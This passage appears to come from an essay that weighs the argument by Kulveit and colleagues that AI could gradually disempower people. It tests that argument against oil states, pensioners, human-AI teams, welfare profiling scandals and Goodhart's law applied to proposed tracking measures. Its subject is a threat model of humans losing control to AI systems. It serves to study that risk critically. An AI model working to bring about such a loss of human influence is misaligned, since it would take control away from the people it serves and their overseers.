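Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one system to weaken the others. Companies could spend their profits from AI on lobbying against rules that protect human jobs. A government could tax AI and share out the money, but people would then depend on the state for their income while the state depended less on them. In a milder outcome, people stay rich but decide little. In the worst outcome, machines outbid people for land and energy, and people can no longer afford necessities.

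The comparison with oil states is the argument's best evidence, but it is only partial. Norway has large oil revenues and has remained a democracy, but it was a democracy before it found the oil, and it still taxes its citizens heavily. Pensioners also fit the argument poorly, because they do little paid work, yet politicians court them for their votes. Some people can evidently keep their political rights after they stop being economically useful, at least while others still do the work.

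An intermediate step may be easier to observe. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win business while their work reflects human values less well, people could start to lose influence while they still hold the jobs.

The argument needs people's loss of influence to be permanent as well as large. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that dependence on AI does not have to lead to disempowerment, which also requires that people permanently lose any realistic means of regaining their influence. There is no evidence for this final step. Jedlička would expect people to resist well before it. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but argue that companies and states that hold back will lose out to those that do not. That seems a serious problem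 for a single company or country, but less so for a group of countries that agree on common rules.

This account also contains the most convincing version of the shared-cause claim. Profit is a tolerable proxy for human welfare while companies need human workers and customers. If companies stopped needing people, profit could keep rising while welfare fell, an extremal failure like the one with the fields. This could happen even if no machine pursued a goal like making paperclips and every AI system did what its owner asked.

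The profiling scandals may show, on a small scale, how people fare when an economy does not need them. Benefit claimants usually pay little tax and cannot threaten to withhold their labour, and governments took years to correct the wrongs. But claimants could still vote, go to court and talk to journalists, who relied on human judges and readers to act on what they found. The scandals do not show whether those protections would survive if most people were in the claimants' position.

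Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the change with measures such as AI's share of economic output and the share of major company decisions made mostly by AI. These measures would be useful, but Goodhart's law would apply to them too. If a government required humans to make a minimum share of decisions, a company could meet the target by having employees approve AI's decisions without reviewing them.
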